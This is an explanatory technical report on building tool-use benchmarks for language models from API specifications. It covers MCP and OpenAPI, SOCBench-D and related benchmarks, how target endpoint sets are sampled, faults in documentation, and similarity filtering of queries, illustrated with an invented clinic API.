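# Testing language-model tool use against API specifications: building queries with known endpoints and checking that each endpoint is necessary

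## Tool calling, API specifications and the form of a test item

A tool-use benchmark measures how well a language model can operate other software. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude only produce text, so to look up a record or book an appointment, a model has to use other programs. Many of these programs accept requests through a web API (application programming interface), a set of addresses where software can send requests and get data back over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Developers often document a web API in a specification, a file that lists the API's endpoints, which are the individual operations it offers.

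Some benchmark builders choose a handful of endpoints from an API specification, have a language model write a user request that should need exactly those endpoints, and ask a model whether each one is necessary. The system under test then receives the request and has to find the endpoints. This method saves labour because the correct endpoints are known in advance, so nobody has to solve the task by hand. But it depends on the request needing those endpoints and no others, which is harder to establish than it looks.

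### How a language model calls a tool

A tool, in this context, is a piece of functionality that a developer has described to the model. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, a description consists mainly of a name, a text on when and how to use the tool, and a schema of its inputs, which lists the fields, their types and which of them are compulsory. The application sends these descriptions to the model together with the user's message. The model can then reply in ordinary prose, or it can emit a tool call, a small piece of structured data with the name of a tool and values for its inputs. A call for sending a text message might look like this:

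```json
{"name": "sendSms",
 "arguments": {"to": "555-0142", "text": "Your appointment is on Tuesday at 9:30."}}
```

At this point no message has gone out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application reads the call, sends the text message, and returns the result to the model in a new request that includes the conversation so far. The model then either makes another call, repeating the cycle, or writes its final answer. Booking an appointment takes several rounds because the booking call needs a patient number and a slot number, which the model can get only from earlier calls.

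Every call to a developer's own tools passes through the application, which can keep a complete trace (the recorded sequence of calls made during a task) for testers to examine. The model sees only the tools' descriptions and results, not the code behind them, so a poor description can make a capable model fail.

Descriptions also count towards the amount of text the model can read at once, and developers pay for them as input. OpenAI suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, and for larger collections it offers a search tool that lets the model load more descriptions when it needs them. Having more tools can also reduce performance. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which performance fell by between 7 and 85% as the number of tools grew. A large company's API can have hundreds of endpoints, so something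 has to narrow them down before the model makes its first useful call, and a benchmark can test that narrowing separately from the later steps.

### What an OpenAPI specification contains

OpenAPI is the usual format for describing web APIs. The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines it as a description that lets people and computers understand what a service can do without access to its source code. An OpenAPI file is structured plain text. The fragment below describes two endpoints for an invented clinic, one that lists a doctor's free slots and one that books an appointment.

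```yaml
paths:
  /doctors/{id}/slots:
    get:
      operationId: listDoctorSlots
      description: Lists the free slots of one doctor.
      parameters:
        - name: id
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: {type: string}
        - name: from
          in: query
          description: First day to search.
          schema: {type: string, format: date}
      responses:
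        '200':
          description: Free slots, earliest first.
          content:
            application/json:
              schema:
                type: array
                items:
                  type: object
                  properties:
                    slotId: {type: string}
                    start: {type: string, format: date-time}
  /appointments:
    post:
      operationId: createAppointment
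      description: Books a free slot for a patient.
      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              required: [patientId, slotId]
              properties:
                patientId: {type: string}
                slotId: {type: string}
      responses:
        '201':
          description: The appointment now exists.
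```

The path is an address within the API, with braces around any part that changes from call to call. The method is the kind of action, such as GET, which reads data, or POST, which usually creates something. Parameters are values sent in the address or alongside it, while the request body carries a larger block of data, here the patient and the slot. The response schema describes the structure of the data returned. All of these can have plain-language descriptions.

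In the rest of this report, "endpoint" means the combination of a method and a path, as it usually does in benchmark papers, so GET /appointments and POST /appointments are two endpoints. The OpenAPI Initiative uses "endpoint" for the path alone and "operation" for a method on that path.

Turning an endpoint into a tool mostly means copying parts of its specification. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) creates one tool for each endpoint of a REST API, the prevailing style of web API, and distributes the parts of the specification as follows.

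| Part of the specification | In the fragment | Place in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Path and method | GET /doctors/{id}/slots | The code that sends the HTTP request |
| operationId | listDoctorSlots | Name |
| Descriptions | "Lists the free slots of one doctor." | Text that the model reads |
| Parameters | id, from | Input schema |
| Request body | patientId, slotId | Input schema |
| Response schema | A list of slots with start times | Output schema |

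When the model calls the tool, the tool's code puts each argument back in its place in the HTTP request and adds the login credentials. Bandlamudi and colleagues also append an example input to the description to discourage the model from inventing values. OpenAPI makes both an endpoint's description and its operationId optional, so a valid file may give a model little more than a path to work from.

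### What the Model Context Protocol adds

A tool needs an agreed format for its descriptions and calls if it is to work with more than one application. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the application that hosts the model connects to it as a client. The *Tools* section of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines two main messages. The client sends tools/list to get each tool's name, description, input schema and, if there is one, output schema. It sends tools/call with a tool's name and arguments to get the result.

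The standard also distinguishes two kinds of tool-call error. An unknown tool or a malformed message produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely repair. A date in the wrong format or a failure in the API behind the tool produces an ordinary result, marked as an error and with an explanation, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. A test that fails the model at the first error of either kind is therefore stricter than one that waits until the end of the task.

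The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, and each request now carries its own context. A server that has to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, should return an identifier that the model passes as an argument in later calls. This makes dependencies between tools visible in the data, because a tool that adds an item to a basket needs an identifier from the tool that creates the basket.

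MCP standardises how clients interact with tools but does not settle which tools a server should offer, as *DADL* (2026), a proposal for describing large tool libraries, points out. Mastouri and colleagues examined 116 official MCP servers and found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the vendor's REST API. GitHub's tool for searching repositories, for instance, takes almost the same parameters as the endpoint GET /search/repositories. The same researchers built a generator that turns each endpoint in an OpenAPI file into a tool. In their sample, 76% of the resulting tools worked, and 94.2% did after automatic repair of the specifications.

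Among the 42 MCP servers with a matching OpenAPI file, the median server exposed 19% of the API's operations. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, while its MCP server has 51 tools. A benchmark whose catalogue contains every endpoint in a specification therefore makes the model search through more candidates than a typical MCP server does, because the server's developer has already excluded most of them. Some MCP tools also combine several endpoints, so a list of correct endpoints can't always be converted directly into a list of correct tools.

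### The test item and the clinic example

In this method, a test item is a pair (q, T), where the query q is a request in ordinary language and the target set T holds the endpoints that the benchmark records as the correct answer. The tested system gets the query and some form of access to the catalogue, the full list of endpoints it may choose from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Service Discovery* (Pesl, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of test item for its benchmark SOCBench-D, the fullest published example of the method.

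The invented clinic has a catalogue of eight endpoints, small enough to check by eye.

| Letter | Endpoint | Function |
|---|---|---|
| P | GET /patients | Finds patients by name, with their number, phone and email address |
| D | GET /doctors | Lists doctors and their specialties |
| S | GET /doctors/{id}/slots | Lists the free slots of one doctor |
| F | GET /free-slots | Lists free slots in a specialty, across doctors |
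| A | POST /appointments | Books a slot for a patient |
| M | POST /sms | Sends a text message |
| E | POST /emails | Sends an email |
| I | GET /invoices | Lists a patient's invoices |

The query is "Book Ana Ruiz the earliest cardiology appointment next week and text her the time", and the target set is {P, D, S, A, M}. P supplies Ana Ruiz's patient number and phone number, and D lists the clinic's cardiologists. The system calls S once for each cardiologist, compares the results, books the earliest slot with A, and sends the time with M. The set excludes I and E because the request doesn't involve invoices and asks for a text, not an email. F complicates the choice of target set because a single call to it can do the work of D and S together, so a system that answers {P, F, A, M} would also get Ana Ruiz her appointment.

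The target set contains no argument values, order of calls or expected final answer, and it includes S only once however many cardiologists there are. The answer is left out for a practical reason, which *RestGPT* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives for its own benchmark, RestBench. RestBench is a collection of human-written requests to the film database TMDB and the music service Spotify, and one of them is for the director of today's most trending movie. The answer changes from day to day, but the endpoints that lead to it stay the same. RestBench does keep the order of calls, and its answer key is a path of one to four endpoints.

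### Finding, calling and completing

A benchmark can use an item like the clinic's to test three different things: whether a system finds the endpoints, whether it calls them correctly, and whether it completes the task.

Finding only requires the system to return a list, which the tester compares with {P, D, S, A, M}. Neither the clinic nor any appointment has to exist.

Correct calling means getting the arguments right, for example the right Ana Ruiz if there are two, next week's dates in the format that S expects, and a slot number that S returned. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) tests this with nearly 400 tasks on four real APIs. Bandlamudi and colleagues start from a valid API request, have a model rephrase it as a user's instruction, and give that instruction to an agent, a model that runs in the tool-calling loop. They then compare what the agent gets back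 with the result of sending the original request directly. The agent has to pick the tool from a small group of similar ones, so the test also involves some finding, though far less than searching a whole catalogue would.

The tester judges completion by the state of the world afterwards and need not consider how the system got there. In this example, the clinic's diary should hold the earliest cardiology slot under Ana Ruiz's name, and she should have received a text with the right time.

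These results can differ. Song and colleagues measured two of them on the same RestBench items. They counted a path as correct if the system's calls included the recorded endpoints in the recorded order, with other calls allowed in between, and they had people judge whether the result fulfilled the request. With ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and calls, 57% of the paths on TMDB were correct but only 44% of the tasks succeeded, so in at least 13% of the tasks the system called the right endpoints and still failed. On Spotify, 49.1% of the paths were correct and 54.5% of the tasks succeeded. Some tasks there succeeded without the recorded path, either because another route existed, as with F in the clinic, or because the judges were lenient. The models date from 2023 and today's would score far higher, but both gaps could still occur, because a strong model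 can also call the right endpoint with a wrong argument, and an answer key that records one route will miss the others.

### Why SOCBench-D was made

SOCBench-D grew out of a study of endpoint retrieval. *Advanced System Integration* (Pesl, Mathew and colleagues, November 2024) examined how best to split OpenAPI files so that a search system can find the relevant endpoints and leave the rest out of the language model's input. The researchers could test their methods only on RestBench, the most extensive benchmark they had found, which covers two entertainment services. They named this as a main limitation, noted that a benchmark across many domains was missing, and announced an extended version of the work. That version, published in 2025, introduced SOCBench-D, a set of 550 queries across eleven sectors of the economy, from energy to real estate. A language model wrote the queries to fit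 randomly chosen endpoints. Because the search systems return endpoints for later use and never call them, the benchmark needed only specifications and no working services.

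## Obtaining the API specifications

A benchmark builder can collect the specifications of real services, as in RestBench, or have a language model invent services and write specifications for them, as in SOCBench-D. Real specifications have the sizes, odd names and mistakes that a system will encounter in use. Invented services can cover any subject, and no vendor can change or withdraw them.

### Real specifications

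Song and colleagues built RestBench from the official APIs of TMDB and Spotify, keeping only commonly used endpoints, 54 for TMDB and 40 for Spotify. Six researchers in natural language processing devised requests for different combinations of these endpoints and wrote a solution path for each. Two more checked that every request was solvable and every path correct. This produced 100 test queries for TMDB and 57 for Spotify. Of the TMDB queries, 66 need just two endpoints, while more than half of the Spotify queries need three or four. For example, making a playlist of three Mariah Carey songs on Spotify takes four endpoints, one each to search for the songs, look up the user, create the playlist and add the songs.

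Selecting endpoints by hand probably makes the benchmark easier. Mastouri and colleagues later counted 88 endpoints in Spotify's API, so RestBench's catalogue holds fewer than half of them, and some of the missing ones could be easy to confuse with the targets. Song and colleagues measured the effect of catalogue size with 15 requests that ten TMDB endpoints could solve. As they added more TMDB endpoints, the performance of every method they compared with their own fell.

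*A Public Benchmark of REST APIs* (Decrop, Eraso Lasso et al., MSR 2025) offers a wider choice, with 60 APIs. Decrop and colleagues started with 100 research papers and found 80 APIs in the 29 that met their criteria. They dropped 20 APIs, including nine they could not find and three that no longer existed. For each remaining API, they provide an OpenAPI file and practical details such as its size, price, request limits and whether users need a key.

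The collection has no queries or target sets, so anyone building a test from it would have to write them. Decrop and colleagues made it mainly for research on software testing, and some entries are demonstration programs, such as a mock pet shop, that few people would ask an assistant to use. The APIs range in size from a film database with one path to GitHub with 638. On average, 67% of an API's endpoints use GET and 21% use POST, so queries built from randomly chosen endpoints would mostly be requests for information.

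Builders can also draw on much larger collections, but the services in them may have stopped working. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused test cases from ToolBench, whose catalogue holds more than 16,000 APIs from an online marketplace. The researchers removed the unavailable tools by hand and kept 212 cases in which every tool worked. Unavailable services are a smaller problem for a benchmark that only tests whether a model can find the right API, because their specifications are still usable.

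### How SOCBench-D generates its services

Pesl and colleagues start from the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), whose eleven sectors include health care, utilities and finance. For each sector, their program prompts a language model for five services, each with a name and a description. It then prompts the model for ten endpoints per service, each with a method, a path and a description. If the model returns the wrong number of services or endpoints, the program prompts it again.

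The model next writes a full OpenAPI file for each service, and the file has to pass three checks in this order:

1. The program compares the endpoints in the file with the list of ten, and they must match exactly.
2. A validator, which is ordinary software and not a language model, checks that the file follows the OpenAPI standard.
3. A language model judges whether the file is valid, reasonable and specific to the sector.

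When a check fails, the program gives the model the file and the error message and asks for a correction. If the model can't fix the error, the program discards the file and has the model write a new one from the same list of endpoints.

Each sector has five services with ten endpoints each, and these 50 endpoints form the catalogue for that sector's queries. The model writes ten queries per sector. Pesl and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times, with new services each time, to reduce the influence of chance. Across 11 sectors, the five resulting benchmark instances contain a total of 550 queries, 275 services and 2,750 endpoints.

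The first two checks are reliable but shallow. A correction that deletes a troublesome parameter could pass both, and only the third check might catch the loss. *Agent4Spec* (2026), which uses language models to improve specifications, provides some evidence about such corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected all the syntax errors the researchers had planted, but revising a whole file was harder, and a model could produce a complete file without repairing it correctly.

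None of the three checks compares one service with another, so two invented health-care services could both have an endpoint that lists patients, and either might then serve the same query. The checks also don't establish that a patient number from one service would work in the other, which matters if a query needs both.

An invented service exists only as its specification, so the specification can't misdescribe it. Specifications inferred for existing services can be wrong. *OASIS* (2026), which covers this kind of inference, warns that language models can invent paths or parameters, and that nobody can detect this without sending requests to the service. But nobody can call an invented service, so SOCBench-D can't test calling or completion unless someone builds the services.

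### How generated services differ from real ones

Pesl and colleagues concede that their generated services may be less extensive than comparable real ones and that the endpoint descriptions in their files are shorter. This weakens their measurements of how much text each search method saves, because such methods are needed when specifications are long.

The services in SOCBench-D are also small. Each has ten endpoints, so a sector of five services has 50. Mastouri and colleagues tested 77 real APIs, and the median one has 73 endpoints. Stripe's payments API has 583. A large API often has many endpoints for the same kind of object, such as several ways to retrieve an invoice, and a system has to tell them apart. Five small, unrelated services are likely to have fewer endpoints that are easy to confuse, so a high score on SOCBench-D may not carry over to an API like Stripe's.

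Pesl and colleagues nevertheless argue that their results are general, because GICS is meant to cover every industry and any further domain would fall within one of its sectors. But the sectors don't quite cover even the subject matter of APIs. GICS has no sector for government, and Decrop and colleagues' collection includes an API for data on public procurement in Vietnam.

A bigger weakness is that a sector determines only what an API is about, while the difficulty of finding an endpoint also depends on how many others there are, how similar they are and how well their developers described them. SOCBench-D barely varies these factors, because every service has ten endpoints and a model wrote all the files from the same prompt templates. For a given search method, recall (the share of target endpoints that the system returns) had a standard deviation of only about 3 to 4%. This suggests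 that subject matter makes little difference when the services are otherwise alike, but not that the results would hold for services that differ in other ways.

The only real services in the study are the two in RestBench, both from the communication sector, and Pesl and colleagues themselves call for more real-world data. A direct test of their claim would use real APIs from several sectors and check whether the same search methods perform best.

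### How faulty documentation changes the test

Real specifications are often incomplete or wrong. *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (Mazhar, Wang and Mäntylä, 2026) cites a study in which 40% of 91 public specifications produced errors when a correct client called the API, though some of the faults were in the services. It also cites a study in which almost 99% of more than 1,000 specifications contained some mismatch.

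In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public OpenAPI files to measure what specifications leave out. Only 70.6% had any description, and 7.5% had a list of permitted values in the schema. In 40.1% of the files, at least one restriction on a parameter appeared only in prose, where software can't enforce it.

An omission like this can produce a wrong answer without an error message. One commercial endpoint for finding people returned 28,417 results for the seniority "vp" and none for "vice_president", and it reported success both times. Li and colleagues gave twelve models tasks on live endpoints. When the description gave only examples of the permitted values, the models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. After the researchers put the full list in the schema, the models made this error in none of 89 attempts. Some of the researchers work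 for Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the endpoints, but the result is still credible because only the schema changed. If a benchmark counted the 88 failures against the models, it would mostly be measuring the quality of the documentation.

Bandlamudi and colleagues found a similarly large effect on 134 test cases for FreshService, a ticketing system. Adding one example input to each tool's description raised the share of cases without errors from 11% to 76%, with the same model and API. Most of the improvement was in the arguments. Argument type errors fell from 50% of cases to 10%, while wrong tool choices fell from 7% to 3%.

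The effect on completed tasks can be much smaller. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 write full documentation for the ToolBench APIs, then removed parts of it. GPT-4o completed 64.9% of tasks with the full version and 62.4% with no descriptions. The open model Qwen2.5-72B fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models can often work out what a tool does from its name and parameters. Measuring completed tasks may also explain part of the contrast with Bandlamudi and colleagues' results, since an agent can make a bad call, correct it and still complete the task.

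Whether a defect in a specification matters depends on what the benchmark tests. In the experiments by Mastouri and colleagues, all 81 sampled GitHub calls and all 151 Stripe calls failed because the specification files declared the login method incorrectly or not at all, and all of them worked after repair. A benchmark for finding endpoints would not have revealed the problem, because a system doesn't need to log in to pick an endpoint from a list.

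Poor descriptions do affect finding, especially when several tools can do the same job. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 with wrong explanations of parameters. They also had models choose between servers with equivalent functions, and the server whose description met their quality standard got 72% of the choices, compared with the 20% it would have got from an even split. In the clinic, a system might likewise choose F over D and S because F has the clearer description, and lose marks for it.

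Gaps in a specification can also make a correct target set look incomplete. Suppose the clinic's specification omitted the phone number from P's response schema. The real endpoint would still return the number, but the file wouldn't show where to get it for Ana Ruiz's text message. A model checking the target set might then conclude that an endpoint was missing.

A builder can leave such faults in place or repair them. A company that wants to know whether an assistant will work with its API should leave them, because its users will meet the same faults. Repairing them gives a fairer comparison between models. Testing with both versions of the specification shows how much of the score depends on the documentation. Mazhar and colleagues did something similar for software-testing tools, changing the specifications of two systems but not the services themselves. Swapping HTTP methods made the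 tools perform worse on every type of measure. Loosening the restrictions on inputs reduced the quality of requests and responses but left code coverage unchanged.

### What a builder has to record

Other people can interpret or repeat the test only if the builder documents how the catalogue came about.

| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Origin | Vendor's file, third-party copy, conversion from another format, or generated file |
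| Version | Version number, date of download and a stored copy |
| Selection | Endpoints left out, and the reason |
| Generation | Model, prompts, checks and number of discarded files |
| Repairs | Every change to the original file |
| Licence | Permission to republish the file, and terms for calling the service |
| Exposure in training | Dates on which the API and the benchmark became public, and each tested model's training cutoff |

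The version of the specification matters because APIs change and copies differ. Decrop and colleagues took their Spotify file from a GitHub repository because, according to a community post, Spotify hadn't updated its official documentation in years. Their figures for the GitHub API add up to 965 endpoints, while the file that Mastouri and colleagues used has 1,114. A target set that is correct for the smaller file may not be the only correct set for the larger one, since any added endpoint could substitute for one in the set.

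A vendor may let anyone download a specification without letting them republish it, and a benchmark that can't include its own catalogue is hard to reproduce. Permission to republish is separate from the terms, prices and request limits for calling the service. A benchmark builder who generates the services avoids the vendors' terms but should still publish the files under a clear licence.

Models' training data probably includes the documentation of well-known services such as Spotify. A model that has memorized the endpoint for adding songs to a playlist may find it without using the description, and would do worse on a company's private API. Memorization could partly explain why Xiong and colleagues saw only a small drop when they removed descriptions. A builder can check for it by asking the model to name a service's endpoints without showing it the specification, or by renaming the endpoints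 and repeating the test.

Generated services are new to every model at first, but may not stay new once published. SOCBench-D's data has been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on its specifications, queries and target sets. Exposure to the target sets is worse than exposure to the specifications, because a model could then reproduce a target set without searching. A builder can avoid this by generating new services with the same program and keeping them private until the test is over.

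## Choosing the target endpoints and writing the query

Besides a catalogue, the builder needs queries, each with a target set of endpoints. For RestBench, people wrote both the queries and the target sets. Alternatively, a program can choose the target set and a language model can write a query to fit it. The chosen endpoints then limit what the query can be about, so choosing endpoints that nobody would use together leads to an unrealistic query.

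### How SOCBench-D makes a query

Pesl and colleagues choose the endpoints at random. For each query in a sector, their program goes through these steps:

1. It draws the size of the target set from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.
2. It picks that many endpoints at random from the sector's 50.
3. It gives a language model the sector's OpenAPI files and the target set, and the model writes a query.
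4. It prompts a language model to check whether the query needs exactly the target set, and asks for a revision if it doesn't.
5. It compares the query with those it has already accepted for the sector. If the new query is too similar to one of them, the program discards it and returns to step 1, so the target set changes too.

With this mean and standard deviation, about 79% of draws from the normal distribution (the bell curve) would give a target set of three to seven endpoints after rounding to the nearest whole number.

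Pesl and colleagues don't say how the program rounds the size of the target set, or what it does when the result is zero or below. With ordinary rounding, this would happen in about 1.2% of draws, or roughly seven times in 550. An empty target set is useless because there is nothing to find, and calculating recall would require dividing by zero. The code is public, so anyone who reuses the procedure can check how it handles this case. A new benchmark should set a minimum size and state it.

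### What random sampling does to the query

If five endpoints are picked at random from a sector with five services of ten endpoints each, the probability that none comes from a given service is C(40, 5) / C(50, 5), or 31.1%, where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to pick five endpoints from n. The set therefore includes endpoints from an average of 5 × (1 − 0.311) ≈ 3.4 services. The probability that all five endpoints come from the same service is 5 × C(10, 5) / C(50, 5), or about 0.06%.

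| Services in a random set of five endpoints | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 45.7% |
| 4 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% |

Suppose the clinic is one of five services in a health-care sector, along with a pharmacy, an insurer, a laboratory and a fitness tracker. A typical random set of five endpoints might contain the clinic's invoices, the pharmacy's stock check and delivery booking, the insurer's claim form and the tracker's endpoint for deleting a workout. The model has to write one query that needs all five endpoints, and since they have no common purpose, it can do little more than join separate requests with "and". It might write "Show me Ana Ruiz's invoices, check whether the pharmacy has ibuprofen and book a delivery for Friday, file a claim for my physiotherapy, and delete yesterday's run."

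Random sets also tend to leave out endpoints that others depend on. If a random set of five from a catalogue of 50 contains the clinic's booking endpoint A, the chance that it also contains P, which returns the patient number, is 4 in 49, or about 8%. Without P, the query has to include the number, as in "Book slot 4471 for patient 2093". Most people asking an assistant for an appointment would give a name instead, though some users type such numbers.

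Queries of this kind are convenient for the builder because each clause matches one endpoint, which makes it easy to see that the query needs all of them. The clinic's natural request, by contrast, does not mention a list of doctors, and F can replace D and S. But queries written as lists of separate errands are less realistic, and the system doesn't have to break a goal into steps. This favours systems like the Discovery Agent that Pesl and colleagues tested, which splits a query into smaller tasks and searches for each one.

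### Sampling from related services

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) had already encountered this problem in *ToolLLM*, when they built ToolBench from 3,451 services on an online marketplace. Random combinations from the whole marketplace often gave unrelated services that no single instruction could cover naturally, so the researchers used the marketplace's own groupings: 49 broad categories, such as sports and finance, and more than 500 narrower collections. For queries across services, their program picked two to five services from one group and at most three endpoints from each service.

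ChatGPT then received the documentation of these endpoints, along with three examples written by experts. It wrote ten queries and named the relevant endpoints for each, which became the query's target set. The model in ToolBench can therefore leave out endpoints that don't fit, whereas the model in SOCBench-D has to use every endpoint it gets. But the only check on the selection at this stage was whether the named endpoints existed in the sample, so a wrong choice of real endpoints would pass this check. The procedure produced nearly 200,000 pairs of a query and a target set, about 87,000 of them within a single service.

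Endpoints in the same category don't necessarily serve a common purpose. SOCBench-D also effectively samples within a category, because each of its catalogues covers one sector. The invented health-care services above show how much such services can differ in purpose. The prompt for ToolBench even encourages odd combinations. In its sample query, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe, asks for cat facts and basketball news as inspiration, and needs a hotel in Houston for a party to celebrate the birth.

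One of the expert-written examples also has an incorrect target set. The user is planning a birthday party and asks for random words as themes, news about party trends and details of local hotels. The available services provide quotations, random words, news and chemical elements, so none of them can find a hotel. ChatGPT was supposed to imitate these examples. Later measurements of errors in ToolBench suggest that the problem extended beyond them.

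The method is still in use. *ToolSearcher* (2026), which trains models to select tools, takes its training data from queries built this way. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples two to five tools from one of 13 domains, but also controls how the calls relate to each other. For calls that must run in sequence, the model writes one step at a time, and each later step has to use a specific value from an earlier result. For calls that can run in parallel, it writes the query and all the calls together.

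UniToolCall also makes the search harder on purpose by having the tested model choose from 20 tools, including the target tools, others with similar descriptions and five random ones. Similar tools are a better test than random ones, but they are also the most likely to work as substitutes for the target tools. If a program added F to the clinic's candidates because F resembles S, the query would have a second correct answer.

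### Sampling connected tools

A builder can also choose tools by whether they can pass data to each other, rather than by category. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) represents a collection of tools as a graph, where each tool is a point and an arrow leads from one tool to another that can follow it. A program picks a single tool, a chain of tools or a branching structure without loops. GPT-4 then writes a request that needs those tools in that arrangement, along with the steps and the argument values.

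TaskBench has three such graphs. One covers 23 kinds of AI model from the platform Hugging Face, and another 40 multimedia tools. In both, an arrow means that the output of one tool has the right type for the input of the next, so a tool that produces an image can feed any tool that accepts one. The third graph covers 40 everyday services such as shopping and travel, and an arrow means only that one service can come after another. It has 1,560 arrows, which is 40 × 39, so every service has an arrow to every other. Any selection from this graph therefore counts as connected, so the sampling is no more selective than a random draw.

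Even where the arrows exclude some combinations, matching types is a weak requirement. One request in TaskBench is to make an image from a sound file, merge it with a photograph, colour the result in the style of a third file, and then extract any text from it. Each tool can use the previous tool's output, but it's hard to imagine anyone wanting this. Shen and colleagues had people check 148 samples and found errors in 18, including impractical requests. One of these supplied a sentence that praised a training video and asked for the video to be sped up. It then asked for the sentence's sentiment, a longer version of the sentence, the video's address and a faster copy of the video.

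Three experts rated samples of TaskBench requests from 1 to 5, and compared them with requests from two other methods.

| Method | Naturalness | Complexity | Match between request and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 sees the sampled tools and their connections | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 |
| GPT-4 sees the sampled tools only | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 chooses the tools itself | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 |

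The connections made the requests more natural but hardly changed how well the tools matched them. The comparison doesn't show how much connected sampling improves on random sampling, because the version without connections still used tools that the program had sampled from the graph and only left the arrows out of the prompt. The low score for GPT-4's own choices is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the definition of naturalness included how typical the dependencies between tools were. A simple, plausible request with few dependencies might have scored badly.

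For an OpenAPI catalogue, a builder could draw an arrow from one endpoint to another only if the first returns a particular value that the second requires. In the clinic, P would lead to A because it returns the patient number, and S would lead to A because it returns the slot number. Matching types alone would be nearly useless here, since patient, doctor and slot numbers are all strings in the specification. This stricter rule would make a set more likely to contain the endpoints that supply each other's inputs. It would not rule out substitutes, because F also returns a slot number, so it would lead to A too.

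### Starting from an existing solution

The methods so far choose endpoints and then look for a request that needs them. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with questions that already have a working solution. The questions come from BIRD, a collection of databases with human-written questions, each paired with an SQL query that retrieves the answer. A program turns each part of the SQL query into a tool call. In one example, the calls filter a table of schools for magnet schools, filter it again by a numerical condition and retrieve a column from the result.

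Elder and colleagues keep an item only if the tool calls return the same result as the original SQL. Every item therefore has a solution that has been run, which is not true of SOCBench-D or TaskBench. The questions are also independent of the tools because people wrote them before the tools existed.

There are three versions of the benchmark, and they differ greatly in what a system has to find.

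| Version | Questions | Tools in total | Tools available per question | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 665 | 7 | 7 | 2.7 |
| SEL | 651 | 1,256 | 49 | 2.9 |
| REST | 1,257 | 1,250 | 125 | 1 |

SLOT has seven general tools, such as one for filtering and one for sorting, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the arguments. SEL turns many of those argument choices into separate tools, such as one for each column of a table. REST is closest to a web API, but each question needs only one endpoint, which a language model wrote to answer it. Its target sets therefore can't test whether a system finds several endpoints that work together. The endpoint's name and description may also closely resemble the question, which would make it easy to find.

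The method can only produce the kinds of tasks found in its source. BIRD's queries read data and never change it, so all the endpoints in REST use GET, and no task can involve an action like booking an appointment. A task may also have more than one working solution. If a SQL query filters a table by two conditions, applying them in the opposite order gives the same result. The match with the original SQL shows that the recorded calls are sufficient, but other sequences of calls may also work.

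### Having a model design the task

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Bench*, have a model find the target tools instead of choosing them in advance. They use 28 live MCP servers that offer 250 tools, and argue that the tools on one server suit each other because their developers designed them to work together. The model, o4-mini, looks for chains in which one tool's output is useful as another's input, within a server or across up to three servers, and designs tasks around them. Unlike a program that samples endpoints, it can invent a scenario that gives the chain a purpose.

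A generated task is then kept only if it scores at least 9 out of 10 for solvability, meaning that the available tools can complete it, and at least 5 out of 10 for practical utility. The low threshold for utility suggests that some contrived tasks will get through, although people also checked that the tasks were realistic and could be carried out. The final benchmark has 104 tasks, of which 56 use a single server.

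The drawback of this freedom is that the tasks have no exact target set. One task concerns melanoma patients whose tumours become resistant to treatment, and calls for research papers, clinical trials, reports of side effects and several other things. The benchmark lists 21 useful tools for it, including separate ones for searching PubMed, arXiv and bioRxiv. A good answer could do without many of them, so the number a system used would be a poor measure of quality. Wang, Chang and colleagues instead have a model judge the answer and how the system reached it, using the chain of dependencies as a reference. To score endpoint retrieval, a builder would have to reduce such a list to the tools the task needs.

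### How the similarity filter works

SOCBench-D's last step compares a new query with the earlier ones by means of an embedding model. Such a model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

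similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "Book a cardiology appointment" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and "Reserve a visit to a heart specialist" has (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If "Delete yesterday's run" has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the first text is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

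Pesl and colleagues use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to compare queries, and reject a query if its similarity to an earlier one in the same sector reaches 0.8. In the example, the program would reject the request for a heart specialist after accepting the one for a cardiology appointment. This keeps the ten queries in a sector from testing the same thing. The threshold depends on the embedding model, since another model could give the same pair of texts a different score.

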